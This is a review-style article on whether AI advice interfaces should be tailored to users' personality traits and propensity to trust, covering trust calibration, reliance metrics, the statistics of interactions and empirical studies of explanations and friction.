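# Tailoring AI Interfaces to Users' Personality and Propensity to Trust

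## Trust calibration, personality traits and the parts of an interface that can change

Drivers, doctors and office workers make many decisions with advice from an automated system. Some follow the advice when it is wrong, and others reject it when it is right. Designers try to reduce both errors by changing what the system shows alongside its advice, and most give every user the same screen. A smaller body of work proposes tailoring the interface to something the designer knows about each user, such as a personality trait or a general readiness to trust machines. It is still unclear whether tailoring reduces the errors more than one good interface for everyone does.

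People trusted automation too much or too little before modern AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery, describes cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

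### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice, and it depends on much besides trust. An operator may trust an autopilot but lack the time to engage it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) mention people who have little trust in a system but must use it anyway. Researchers still disagree about what trust is. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, but also distinguishes it from the act of following advice.

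Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how often, and when, the system is right. Trust can match one without matching the other, and Lee and See used separate terms for the two. They used "calibration" for the overall level of trust. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They used "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a system improves from poor to excellent and the user's trust barely changes, resolution is low. "Specificity" is the degree to which trust attaches to one function or one moment. For example, a driver who trusts cruise control on a dry motorway but distrusts it in fog has high specificity.

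Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. More trust reduces under-reliance but tends to increase over-reliance, so maximum trust is a poor design target. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complained in *Trust in automated vehicles* that some researchers still aimed to maximize trust regardless of the technology.

### A worked example with 100 cases

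Suppose a system gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. Ruth follows nearly everything. Tom is wary.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 70 | 67 | 35 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Over-reliance | 28/30 = 93% | 5/30 = 17% |
| Under-reliance | 3/70 = 4% | 35/70 = 50% |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 69 | 60 |

The last row assumes each case has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

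Ruth accepts 95 pieces of advice and Tom accepts 40. Simply making Ruth more sceptical and Tom less so would ignore how well each of them tells right advice from wrong. Ruth follows 96% of the right advice and 93% of the wrong, so she barely distinguishes them. Tom follows 50% of the right advice and 17% of the wrong. He is much better at telling them apart, but he makes fewer correct decisions than Ruth because the system is right so often that his rejections cause more errors than they prevent.

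Signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no judgements, separates these two quantities. On each case the person forms an impression of how sound the advice looks and accepts it if the impression passes a threshold. Moving the threshold changes how often the person accepts. A second quantity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that right advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes, in standard deviations. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, then

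d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Ruth's d′ is 1.72 − 1.50 = 0.22. Tom's is 0 − (−0.97) = 0.97.

An interface can therefore aim to change how often a person follows advice, or to help the person tell right advice from wrong. It can do the first without doing the second. Suppose a designer adds a delay before every acceptance, and Ruth, out of impatience, drops a third of the advice she would have followed, regardless of its quality. She now follows about 45 right pieces and 19 wrong ones. Her over-reliance falls from 93% to 63%, but her under-reliance rises from 4% to 36%, and her correct decisions fall from 69 to 56. By contrast, if Tom still accepted 40 pieces of advice but chose only right ones, his over-reliance would drop to zero and his correct decisions would rise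 from 60 to 70.

It is also not enough for users to accept advice as often as the system is right on average. If the system gets 70 of 100 answers right, a user who accepts 70% of them at random will still accept about 21 of the 30 wrong ones.

### How researchers measure reliance

In the usual experiment the participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then keeps the answer or changes it. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of their 22 studies. A few studies, sometimes as part of a larger series, showed the advice together with the question.

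Recording the first answer lets researchers compare it with the final one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the first answer to set benchmarks: what the person would have achieved alone, what the AI would have achieved alone, and the best result possible from combining the information in both. The first answer also shows whether the advice changed the person's answer. Suppose Tom had already reached the same wrong answer himself in all five cases where he followed wrong advice. The simple count would still give him 17% over-reliance, although the advice misled him in none of them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already agrees with the advice.

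In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced a scoring scheme that deals with this by dropping the cases of initial agreement. The table compares it with the simple count for the six most common patterns.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Simple count | Count of disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
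| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | left out |

Two ratios can be calculated from the right-hand column. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Indiscriminate caution like Ruth's tends to raise relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance, so a study that reports both will reveal it.

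Many studies report less than that. Raees and Papangelis counted 13 that measured over-reliance, only 8 that measured under-reliance, 10 that measured relative AI reliance and 9 that measured relative self-reliance. If a study reports only a fall in over-reliance, readers can't tell whether people judged the advice better or just followed less of it. Two other popular measures, the share of decisions that agree with the AI and the share that people switch after seeing its advice, don't account for correctness. The term "over-reliance" can also mislead anyone comparing studies, since the 2023 scheme uses it only for switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

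Trust questionnaires are a weaker test of calibration because they usually produce one score for the whole system, whereas calibration depends on particular cases. Raees and Papangelis also warn that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Collecting ratings for each case does not fully solve the problem. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK looked at 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. For each prediction, they rated their trust and the prediction's trustworthiness, and estimated its quality. The researchers compared these ratings with the system's actual performance. Participants had great difficulty keeping the three judgements apart. They also made no decision that the advice could have changed, so the experiment provides evidence about trust but little about reliance.

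Behavioural studies often lack realism. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, often doing tasks outside their expertise, and 7 simulated the AI.

### Disposition, situation and experience

Tailoring by personality assumes that part of a person's trust exists before they encounter the system. Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, *Trust in automation*, covered 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and divided trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the setting and the person's current state. For example, a driver may trust a car less in heavy rain, or more on a day of low self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) describes its two parts as initial trust, which forms before first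 use, and dynamic trust, which develops during use.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the layers with an older road study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Fifteen drivers new to the technology read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. At the start, their trust could depend only on their disposition, the manual and what they had heard about the technology. Their trust scores on the questionnaire rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Walker and colleagues think the distinction between situational and learned trust is too blurred to be useful, because each situation adds to what the driver learns. They prefer to separate expectations before use from calibration during use.

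That is the more useful distinction for tailoring, since a personality questionnaire can capture only what a person brings to the interaction. Drawing on research into human relationships, Lee and See expected disposition to matter most in ambiguous situations and to matter less as the relationship progresses. But experience does not necessarily produce good calibration quickly. The cruise control scores show trust rising, and trust can rise higher than the system's performance warrants. Ventura and colleagues found no steady improvement in calibration over their 15 cases, though 15 cases give a person little experience with a system.

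### The traits and their questionnaires

A dispositional trait is a stable tendency that a person has before any experience with the system. Researchers measure the following traits by asking people how much they agree with short statements.

Propensity to trust is a person's general readiness to trust technology. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) offers a 14-item scale and a 6-item short form, tested on 669 British adults. The original item pool included the statement "My tendency to trust automated technological systems is high." Scores stayed fairly stable over about a year and correlated at 0.45 with readiness to trust other people, so the two tendencies only partly overlap.

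Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the first scale to measure it in 1982, and a typical item is "I would prefer complex to simple problems." The trait interests interface designers because reading an explanation and answering a question before seeing the AI's advice both take effort.

Personality psychologists most often describe people using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, respondents say how far they see themselves as someone who "is generally trusting". Their answer counts towards their agreeableness score, so that score already includes some of what a propensity-to-trust scale measures.

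In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, cited by Lee and See, participants monitored automation whose reliability stayed constant. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggested that high-trust people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do, and called for more research. The experiment is old, and monitoring a machine differs from weighing its advice, but the result is a reason not to use trust scores to predict over-reliance. In 2026, Raees and Papangelis were still recommending that researchers record users' traits and their behaviour during use to study how personality relates to appropriate reliance.

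### Explanations, uncertainty displays and friction

Ventura and colleagues, for example, showed their participants a panel with a close-up image of a skin lesion and the system's advice, a melanoma score from 0 to 100. A designer can add to this panel or change it in several ways.

An explanation gives the user information about why the system reached its answer. On this panel, the explanation was a saliency map, a coloured layer over the image highlighting the areas that most influenced the score. A user can check whether the highlighted area lies on the lesion or on the healthy skin around it. Other systems list the features that counted most or show similar past cases.

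An uncertainty display is any number, word or graphic that shows the user how likely the answer is to be right. The panel included a reliability score, also from 0 to 100, which was low when the image did not resemble the model's training images. In one case the melanoma score was 98 and the reliability score was 11, meaning the model gave a very firm answer about an unfamiliar kind of image. The reliability score is an indirect signal of accuracy, since the model can still be right about an unfamiliar image. A plainer display might read "The system is right in about 6 of 10 cases like this one."

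Friction is a deliberate obstacle, such as a delay or a request to answer first, meant to make the user think before accepting advice. The skin-lesion panel had none. A version with friction would show the image alone with two buttons, "benign" and "suspicious", and reveal the melanoma score only after the user pressed one. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. A milder version would grey out the "accept" button for ten seconds.

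These changes address different parts of the problem. An explanation or uncertainty display can give users evidence for telling right advice from wrong, if the evidence is sound and they can understand it. A delay only gives users time to apply what they already know, so someone who knows nothing about skin lesions may take longer without judging the advice any better.

In 20 of the 22 studies in the 2026 review, everyone answered before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of friction. To test the effect of friction, researchers need a comparison group that sees the advice right away. Results on explanations from these answer-first studies may also not apply to products that show the advice immediately.

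Averaged across all users, interface changes have had mixed effects on appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the changes that improved it under the conditions tested, and they list example-based explanations, feature-based explanations and displays of AI uncertainty under "no effect". They add that explanations have often increased over-reliance. Each of these findings comes from a handful of studies at most. An average of no effect can also hide gains for some users and losses for others, in which case tailoring might help.

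## What must be true for tailoring to beat one interface for everyone

Most proposals for tailoring by disposition try to correct the error a user seems likely to make. Trusting users get more checks, such as having to answer before the advice appears, while wary users get more evidence of the system's competence, such as its record on similar cases. Both measures assume that a person's trait predicts whether they will accept the system's advice too easily or doubt it more than it deserves.

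Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, propose measuring propensity to trust before people use a system, so that designers can foresee and prevent such problems. Their questionnaire has nine statements about a named technology, covering its competence, good intentions, risks and the legal protection around it. The score is the average answer on a scale from 1 to 5. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about paying by face. Everyone watched a short video about the technology, filled in the questionnaire and then chose a phrase to describe their trust. The researchers compared scores with phrases to set three ranges. A score of 2.30 or below suggests undertrust, 3.61 or above suggests overtrust, and anything in between is adequate.

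Respondents didn't use either system in these surveys, so the ranges aren't tied to how often a system is right. A score of 3.7 could mean too much trust in a poor system or too little in an excellent one. Beltrão and colleagues call the thresholds subjective and the link between disposition and behaviour uncertain. The statements also name the technology, so the score mixes a general readiness to trust with an opinion of facial recognition.

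Other proposals try to fit the interface to the user's way of thinking. In *Individual Differences in Trust in Autonomous Robots*, Matthews, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people how far they would trust a robot to assess threats in written scenarios. The robot either made a physical measurement, such as detecting chemicals or radiation, or judged whether a person was afraid or meant harm. People with high expectations of automation tended to trust the robot in both kinds of scenario, while people with negative attitudes to robots trusted it less when it judged people's emotions or intentions. Matthews and colleagues linked this to two ways of thinking about a robot, as an advanced tool or as a teammate. A designer might therefore show sensor readings to users who think of the robot as a tool, and its reasoning about people to users who think of it as a teammate. That assumes people judge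 advice better when the information fits how they think of the robot, which ratings of written scenarios can't establish.

In *Toward Personalized XAI* (explainable AI), Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) set a broader goal of building AI that works out when and how to explain itself to each user. They started from the premise that not everyone wants explanations or benefits from them. They cite an older study of a film recommender in which 86% of users liked having explanations and 14% did not. They added explanations to the hints in a tutoring program and tested whether users' personality and cognitive abilities changed the explanations' effect.

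Correcting a user's errors and fitting a user's habits can lead to opposite designs. For someone with a low need for cognition, a designer might fit the habit by offering a one-line explanation and no questions, or correct the likely error by making that person answer first. The designer could know that need for cognition matters and still not know which design is right.

### The four premises

Under either approach, tailoring beats a single interface only if four things are true:

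1. Designers can measure the trait.
2. The trait changes how much an interface helps or harms people.
3. The best interface differs between groups.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of sorting some people wrongly.

Even measurement is less secure than it looks. HRI Scale Database's *Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA) Scale* (2025) includes an expert review of a questionnaire that Matthews and colleagues built from their robot scenarios. The reviewers found a report of reliability (whether the items give consistent results) but no test of validity (whether the scores relate to other measures as they should). The developers had also used the same sample to discover how the items group together and to confirm the grouping, though confirmation is much more convincing with new people.

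### The gain from perfect tailoring

Let A(g, i) be the accuracy of group g with interface i, and let p(g) be that group's share of all users. The gain from perfect tailoring is the average of each group's best result minus the best average that any single interface achieves:

gain = Σ p(g) · max over i of A(g, i) − max over i of [Σ p(g) · A(g, i)]

The sums run over the groups. The gain can't be negative, because a designer who tailors can still give every group the same interface.

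In the following invented example, half of the users are wary and half are trusting.

| | Wary users | Trusting users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 74% | 70% | 72% |
| Own answer first | 70% | 76% | 73% |
| Best for each group | 74% | 76% | 75% |

The best single interface asks everyone for their own answer first, which yields 73%. Perfect tailoring yields 75%, a gain of 2 percentage points.

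If the second row instead gave 75% for wary users and 78% for trusting users, answering first would raise accuracy by 1 point for the wary and 8 points for the trusting. That is a large trait-by-interface interaction, but answering first would be the best interface for both groups. Giving it to everyone would yield 76.5%, and so would giving each group its best interface, so tailoring would gain nothing. The gain is zero for any number of groups if one interface is best for all of them, because the two terms of the formula are then the same sum.

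The gain also depends on which interfaces the designer has thought of. If someone invents a third interface that gives wary users 74% and trusting users 76%, the 2-point gain in the first example disappears, because the designer can give everyone the new one.

### The cost of sorting people wrongly

Suppose the designer places each person in the right group with probability q. A wary user then gets plain advice with probability q and the wrong interface otherwise, for an expected accuracy of 70 + 4q. For a trusting user it is 70 + 6q. The average is

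accuracy = 70 + 5q.

Asking everyone to answer first gives 73%, so tailoring does better only if q exceeds 0.6. Sorting users by coin toss gives 72.5%, which is worse than not sorting them. Tailoring beats the single interface by half a percentage point at q = 0.7 and by one point at q = 0.8, half the gain that perfect sorting would give.

The value of q depends on the correlation r between the questionnaire score and whatever really determines which interface suits a person. If both follow a joint normal distribution and the designer splits people at the median, then q = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A q of 0.6 requires an r of about 0.31, and a q of 0.8 requires an r of about 0.81. If propensity to trust technology alone determined which interface suited a person, the designer might still have only a score for trust in other people. These two kinds of trust correlated at 0.45 among the British adults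 described earlier, which would give a q of about 0.65 and a gain of about a quarter of a point.

The surveys by Beltrão and colleagues, which merged phrases into four categories of trust, suggest how much groups overlap in practice. In the facial-recognition survey, the 181 people in the most trusting category had an average score of 3.68, barely above the overtrust threshold of 3.61. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.54. If the scores follow a normal curve, roughly 45% of these people would fall below the threshold and count as having adequate trust. The categories and scores overlap this much even though both are self-reports about the same technology from the same survey, and matching either to later behaviour would be harder.

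The two kinds of sorting mistake can reduce accuracy by different amounts. In the example, giving plain advice to a trusting user lowers accuracy by 6 points, while asking a wary user to answer first lowers it by 4. A designer who is unsure about someone should therefore lean towards asking them to answer first. If the sorting is right for 90% of trusting users and 50% of wary ones, average accuracy is 73.7%. With those percentages reversed, it is 73.3%, even though 70% of users are sorted correctly in both cases.

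Filling in a questionnaire takes time, and somebody has to build and maintain two interfaces. If tailoring must improve accuracy by half a point to justify that time and work, the required q rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

### Aptitudes and learning styles

Psychologists have looked for this kind of pattern in teaching since at least the 1950s. In 1957 Lee Cronbach urged the American Psychological Association to unite the work of experimenters, who compared treatments to find the one with the best average result, with that of testers, who measured how people differed. He wanted a joint science of aptitude-by-treatment interactions, which would find the teaching method or therapy that suited each kind of person. He pointed out that a test that predicts success well is still useless for choosing treatments if the same treatment is best at every score.

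One of Cronbach's examples was an experiment in Vienna in which some children watched a film about a boy at the zoo and others read the text of its soundtrack. Average comprehension hardly differed between the groups, but scores on a general mental test correlated at 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text. By 1975, he was describing the field as flourishing in *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*.

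The research flourished, but its results were inconsistent. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, reviewed the popular belief that pupils learn best when teaching suits their style, such as pictures for "visual learners". As evidence, they wanted experiments that sorted learners by style, randomly assigned the people within each group to different teaching methods, and gave everyone the same final test. The results would have to show a crossover, with a different method working best for each group.

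The lines on a graph can cross even when one interface is best for both groups. If the zero-gain example above is plotted with the two interfaces on the horizontal axis and a line for each group, the wary group's line rises from 74 to 75 and the trusting group's from 70 to 78. The lines cross, although answering first is best for both groups. Pashler and colleagues therefore required that the lines cross when the groups are on the horizontal axis and each line represents a method.

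The reviewers searched a very large literature, in which an earlier review had described 71 different schemes of learning styles. They found only one study of learning styles and classroom teaching that arguably met their standard, and they thought it was weak. It began with 324 gifted school students but sorted only 112 of them into the groups that produced the result, and it excluded outliers without explanation. A better-designed study from 2006 gave people text or diagrams as extra help in an electronics lesson. It used almost 20 measures of whether a person was a verbal or a visual learner, and none supported giving the two kinds of learner different help.

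Learners had fairly stable preferences, but Pashler and colleagues warned that a preference is not evidence of a benefit. Interface designers risk confusing the two when they ask users whether they would like more explanation.

Related research was more encouraging. In a 2007 experiment, students read a textbook chapter with or without questions embedded in the text. The questions helped people who were poor at building a coherent picture of what they read, at least on the material the questions covered. People who were good at it gained nothing and did worse on the other material. Embedded questions resemble friction in an interface, but the result came from one chapter in a laboratory, and Pashler and colleagues said it needed replication. They also found modest evidence that people who strongly believed that outcomes depend on their own actions (an internal locus of control) tended to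 learn more with less guidance, though several of the results were only marginally significant.

They suspected that measures of specific mental processes would be more useful than measures of general ability. If that carries over to advice from machines, a measure of how well someone spots a bad explanation would be a better starting point than a broad personality score, because it is closer to the mental process involved.

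Requiring a crossover in test scores is slightly too strict. Pashler and colleagues accepted, in a footnote, that sorting might be worthwhile if a method helped one group and left the other unaffected. This matters for friction because it takes up users' time. In the earlier case, where answering first gives 75% and 78%, suppose the delay is a burden on every user equivalent to losing 2 points. Answering first then nets 73 for wary users and 76 for trusting users, compared with 74 and 70 for plain advice. The best interface now differs between the groups, and perfect tailoring gains half a point. The formula still works if A stands for accuracy minus the burden of using the interface.

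### Why interactions need large samples

An experiment big enough to show that an interface works on average is usually far too small to show that it works better for some people than for others. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

If N people are split evenly among the four combinations of two interfaces and two trait groups, and scores vary with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. The interaction is the difference between the two groups' effects. Estimating it combines four averages, each from a quarter of the people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as when effects of 15 and 25 points average 20 and differ by 10. With half the size and twice the standard error, the interaction's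 ratio of size to error is a quarter of the average effect's. Since error shrinks only with the square root of N, the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to bring the interaction's ratio up to the same level.

A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a 10% chance of detecting the interaction in the same sample. The few interactions that do reach statistical significance are estimated, on average, at more than three times their true size. A designer who relied on such a result would expect far too much from tailoring.

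The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. If the two effects are 10 and 30, the factor is 4. If they are 0 and 40, it is 1. Tailoring would not improve accuracy in either of these cases or in Gelman's standard one, because one interface is at least as good as the other for both groups. With two groups of equal size, the best interface differs between them only when the interaction is more than twice the average effect, and an interaction that large is easier to detect than the average effect.

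Data Colada, a blog about research methods, similarly compares follow-up studies with an initial study of a single effect. A follow-up meant to show that the effect disappears in some condition needs twice as many people per cell (each combination of condition and treatment) as the initial study. If the effect only shrinks by 70%, the follow-up needs four times as many. If the effect reverses, 30% to 50% more may be enough.

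Even so, testing tailoring takes many people. The table below applies Gelman's standard errors to the two-group example and assumes that people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The last column is the total number of people needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

| What the study tries to detect | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of answering first | 1 point | 4,500 |
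| Interaction, perfect sorting | 10 points | 180 |
| Harm to wary users from answering first | 4 points | 560 |
| Interaction, 70% sorted correctly | 4 points | 1,100 |
| Tailoring against the best single interface, perfect sorting | 2 points | 1,100 |
| Tailoring against the best single interface, 70% sorted correctly | 0.5 points | 18,000 |

The interaction needs the fewest people to detect here because the example has such a strong crossover. When 30% of the people in each labelled group belong in the other one, these sorting errors reduce the difference between the groups' effects from 10 points to 4. At q = 0.6, the people labelled wary would do equally well with either interface, so tailoring breaks even. Smaller interactions also take far more people to detect. According to a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a trial needs 664 people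 to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

Small studies still often report interactions, and Data Colada suspects that many come from trying several analyses and keeping one that gives a significant result. Someone who tests all Big Five traits on two outcomes makes ten comparisons. If the tests are independent and no real interaction exists, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. Another common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. The researcher has to test the difference between the two effects.

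### Which studies test which premises

The following designs run from the most informative about tailoring to the least.

| Design | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Randomly assign people to tailoring by trait or to the best single interface, and compare their decisions | All four premises together, if tailoring wins |
| Measure the trait, randomly assign interfaces within each group, and compare decisions | Whether the trait changes the interface's effect and whether the best interface differs |
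| The same, but compare only ratings of trust or satisfaction | Whether the trait changes the effect on attitudes |
| Relate the trait to trust or reliance under one interface | Whether the trait predicts anything of interest |
| Develop and check a questionnaire | Whether designers can measure the trait |

If tailoring lost in the first design, researchers would not know which premise had failed. The second design is better for finding that out. Researchers can also use it to estimate the gain from tailoring after sorting errors, provided they choose the cut-off score on one set of people and test it on another. Testing it on the same people would overstate the gain.

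The choice of comparison matters as much as the random assignment. Some studies compare people who received the interface meant for them (matched) with people who received the opposite one (mismatched). In the original two-group example, that comparison shows a 5-point advantage, 75% against 70%, although tailoring gains only 2 points over the best single interface. The comparison can even favour tailoring when tailoring does harm. In the case where answering first is best for everyone, at 75% and 78%, a designer might still believe that wary users should get plain advice. Matched users would then average 76% and mismatched users 72.5%, but asking everyone to answer first would give 76.5%.

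## Studies that relate users' traits to trust under a single interface

The easiest way to study personality and trust is to show everyone the same interface and see whether their questionnaire scores predict how they respond. Two such studies, from 2024 and 2025, each tested 149 people and found that the Big Five traits predicted very little. Two others also measured propensity to trust technology, and both linked it to reliance.

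### A toxic-comment filter and a ten-item personality test

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to imagine working for a social media platform that had just installed an AI filter. The filter had labelled 100 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages as toxic or non-toxic, and participants had 20 minutes to check as many as they could. For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the label and showed their weights in a bar chart. For example, one comment complained that political correctness had ruled out the word "bastard". That word had a weight of 0.829, and no other word exceeded 0.030. Participants could correct the label, change a word's weight or add a word.

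Beforehand, participants filled in the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which has two questions for each Big Five trait. Afterwards, they answered eight questions about their trust in the system, for a total score between 8 and 40, and rated from 1 to 5 how well they thought they understood it. A 12-question test, worth up to 15 marks, measured how well they actually understood it. The researchers also measured how much each person engaged in finding the filter's mistakes.

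They used multiple regression, which estimates how well each characteristic predicts an outcome while holding the others constant. The table gives each model's adjusted R², which is the share of the variation between people that the characteristics explain, reduced to account for the number of characteristics. It can be negative when the characteristics explain almost nothing.

| Outcome | Age, gender and AI experience | Big Five traits |
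|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −0.017 (p = 0.93) | −0.015 (p = 0.73) |
| Perceived understanding | 0.024 (p = 0.09) | 0.015 (p = 0.21) |
| Actual understanding | 0.056 (p = 0.01) | 0.111 (p < 0.001), with age included |
| Trust | −0.004 (p = 0.51) | 0.037 (p = 0.06) |

Only the two models of actual understanding were significant. In the model that included personality, people ten years older scored about half a mark lower on the test on average, and so did people one point higher on the seven-point openness scale. The test also covered how to use the interface, so older participants may have had more trouble with the software than with the explanations. People's own ratings of their understanding had a correlation of 0.01 with their test scores, so asking users whether they had understood would not have shown who needed help.

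For trust, an adjusted R² of 0.037 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between the trust predicted from the five traits and the trust people report. A designer who used the traits to guess which users are in the more trusting half would be right 56% of the time, according to the sorting formula in the previous section, compared with 50% by chance. In that section's example, the guesses had to be right 60% of the time for tailoring to break even.

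In the trust model, openness was significant on its own (p = 0.041), and more open people trusted the system slightly less. Nimmo and colleagues found this counter-intuitive and suspected the ten-item questionnaire, which is known to be weakest on openness. Chance is an equally good explanation. The personality models tested 20 links between a trait and an outcome, which would produce one false positive on average. Two links were significant, both for openness (p = 0.026 and p = 0.041). The link between age and understanding, with a p-value below 0.001 in the first set of models, is harder to attribute to chance.

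None of the four outcomes measures reliance. Because the filter was highly accurate, a high trust score did not necessarily mean that a user trusted it too much.

### Longer questionnaires and eight income predictions

In *Explain it Like I'm Me*, Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) set out to check these results with better measures. They used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a ten-question test of AI knowledge, and recorded people's decisions with and without the AI. Of the 252 people who completed the first survey, 149 scored at least 50% on the knowledge test and went on to the main task.

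Participants first predicted alone whether each of eight people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They then judged the same eight people again, without being told of the repetition, this time with the AI's prediction and a chart of how much each fact, such as education or working hours, had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers had picked cases that were ambiguous for the AI, and it was wrong on four of the eight.

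The researchers measured five outcomes: the share of answers people changed, inappropriate reliance, change in confidence, confidence in the AI, and change in trust between questionnaires given before and after the AI-assisted round. On average, people changed 34% of their answers. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency on hard cases.

In the linear models that included every characteristic, none of the 25 links between a Big Five trait and an outcome was significant. The only significant predictor was knowledge of AI. Each extra correct answer on the knowledge test was associated with an increase of about 0.1 points, on a scale from 0 to 6, in confidence in the AI's predictions.

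The ten-item personality test in the 2024 study could have hidden real effects, because noise in a short test weakens its correlations with other measures. If only half the variation in a two-item score reflects the trait, a true correlation of 0.30 will show up as about 0.21. However, the 2025 study used a questionnaire more than four times as long and found no linear effects either. Neuroticism may also have been scored in reverse in the 2024 study, as emotional stability, since it correlated with conscientiousness at +0.39 in that sample and at −0.48 in the 2025 sample. Reverse scoring would change the direction of any 2024 result for neuroticism, though none of those results was significant.

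### The curves that appeared afterwards

After finding little with the linear models, Khadar and colleagues tried generalized additive models, which let the relationship between a characteristic and an outcome follow a curve. The combined models had 14 terms for each outcome. Two of those terms paired a trait with hours of machine learning experience, which is part of a person's background, so they were not trait-by-interface interactions.

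| Outcome | Adjusted R², linear model | Adjusted R², curved model | Terms with p < 0.05, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in trust | 0.066 | 0.260 | 5 |
| Change in confidence | 0.011 | 0.229 | 3 |
| Confidence in the AI | 0.059 | 0.215 | 2 |
| Answers changed | not reported | 0.002 | 0 |
| Inappropriate reliance | not reported | −0.007 | 2 |

Of the 70 terms, 12 were significant, while chance alone would produce 3 or 4 on average. The difference seems too large to be luck, but the outcomes overlap and come from the same people, so false positives can occur together. The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests. A standard correction for 70 tests would require a p-value below 0.0007, and the smallest was 0.003.

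Some results also depend on which other terms are in the model. Knowledge of AI predicted less inappropriate reliance in one of the smaller curved models, but it was not a significant predictor in the combined model (p = 0.895). Agreeableness and conscientiousness became significant in the combined model, although that model explained none of the variation.

Of the personality traits, conscientiousness was most clearly related to the change in people's confidence (p = 0.007). As conscientiousness increased, the change in confidence rose sharply, dipped and then rose a little again. Khadar and colleagues connect this to earlier research on charts and decisions, in which people of average conscientiousness were the most confident. But they had not predicted the shape and describe these analyses as exploratory, and many explanations could fit a curve with two bends. A convincing test would specify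 the curve in advance and check it on new people, which this study did not do.

Even if the curves are real, they describe only what people said about their trust and confidence. The models explained almost nothing about what people did. This may be partly because the measure of inappropriate reliance adds over-reliance and under-reliance together, counting only cases in which the person's first answer disagreed with the AI. A trait that makes people follow more advice of every kind would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance, so the total might not change. Each person's score is also very noisy, because each person saw only four wrong predictions, and only some of those contradicted a correct first answer.

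### Propensity to trust and actual reliance

Küper and Krämer, in *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, measured traits more directly related to technology. In their experiment, 250 people assigned artworks to art periods with advice from an AI. Three traits predicted trust in the AI: propensity to trust, affinity for technology (how much a person likes engaging with technical systems) and the belief that one can control technology. Trust in the AI in turn affected reliance.

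A follow-up with experts confirmed only one of the three. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 dermatologists through a German professional association. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw a simulated AI's rating, and could then move the slider. The AI gave no explanations and was wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions. The doctors knew it was about 80% accurate.

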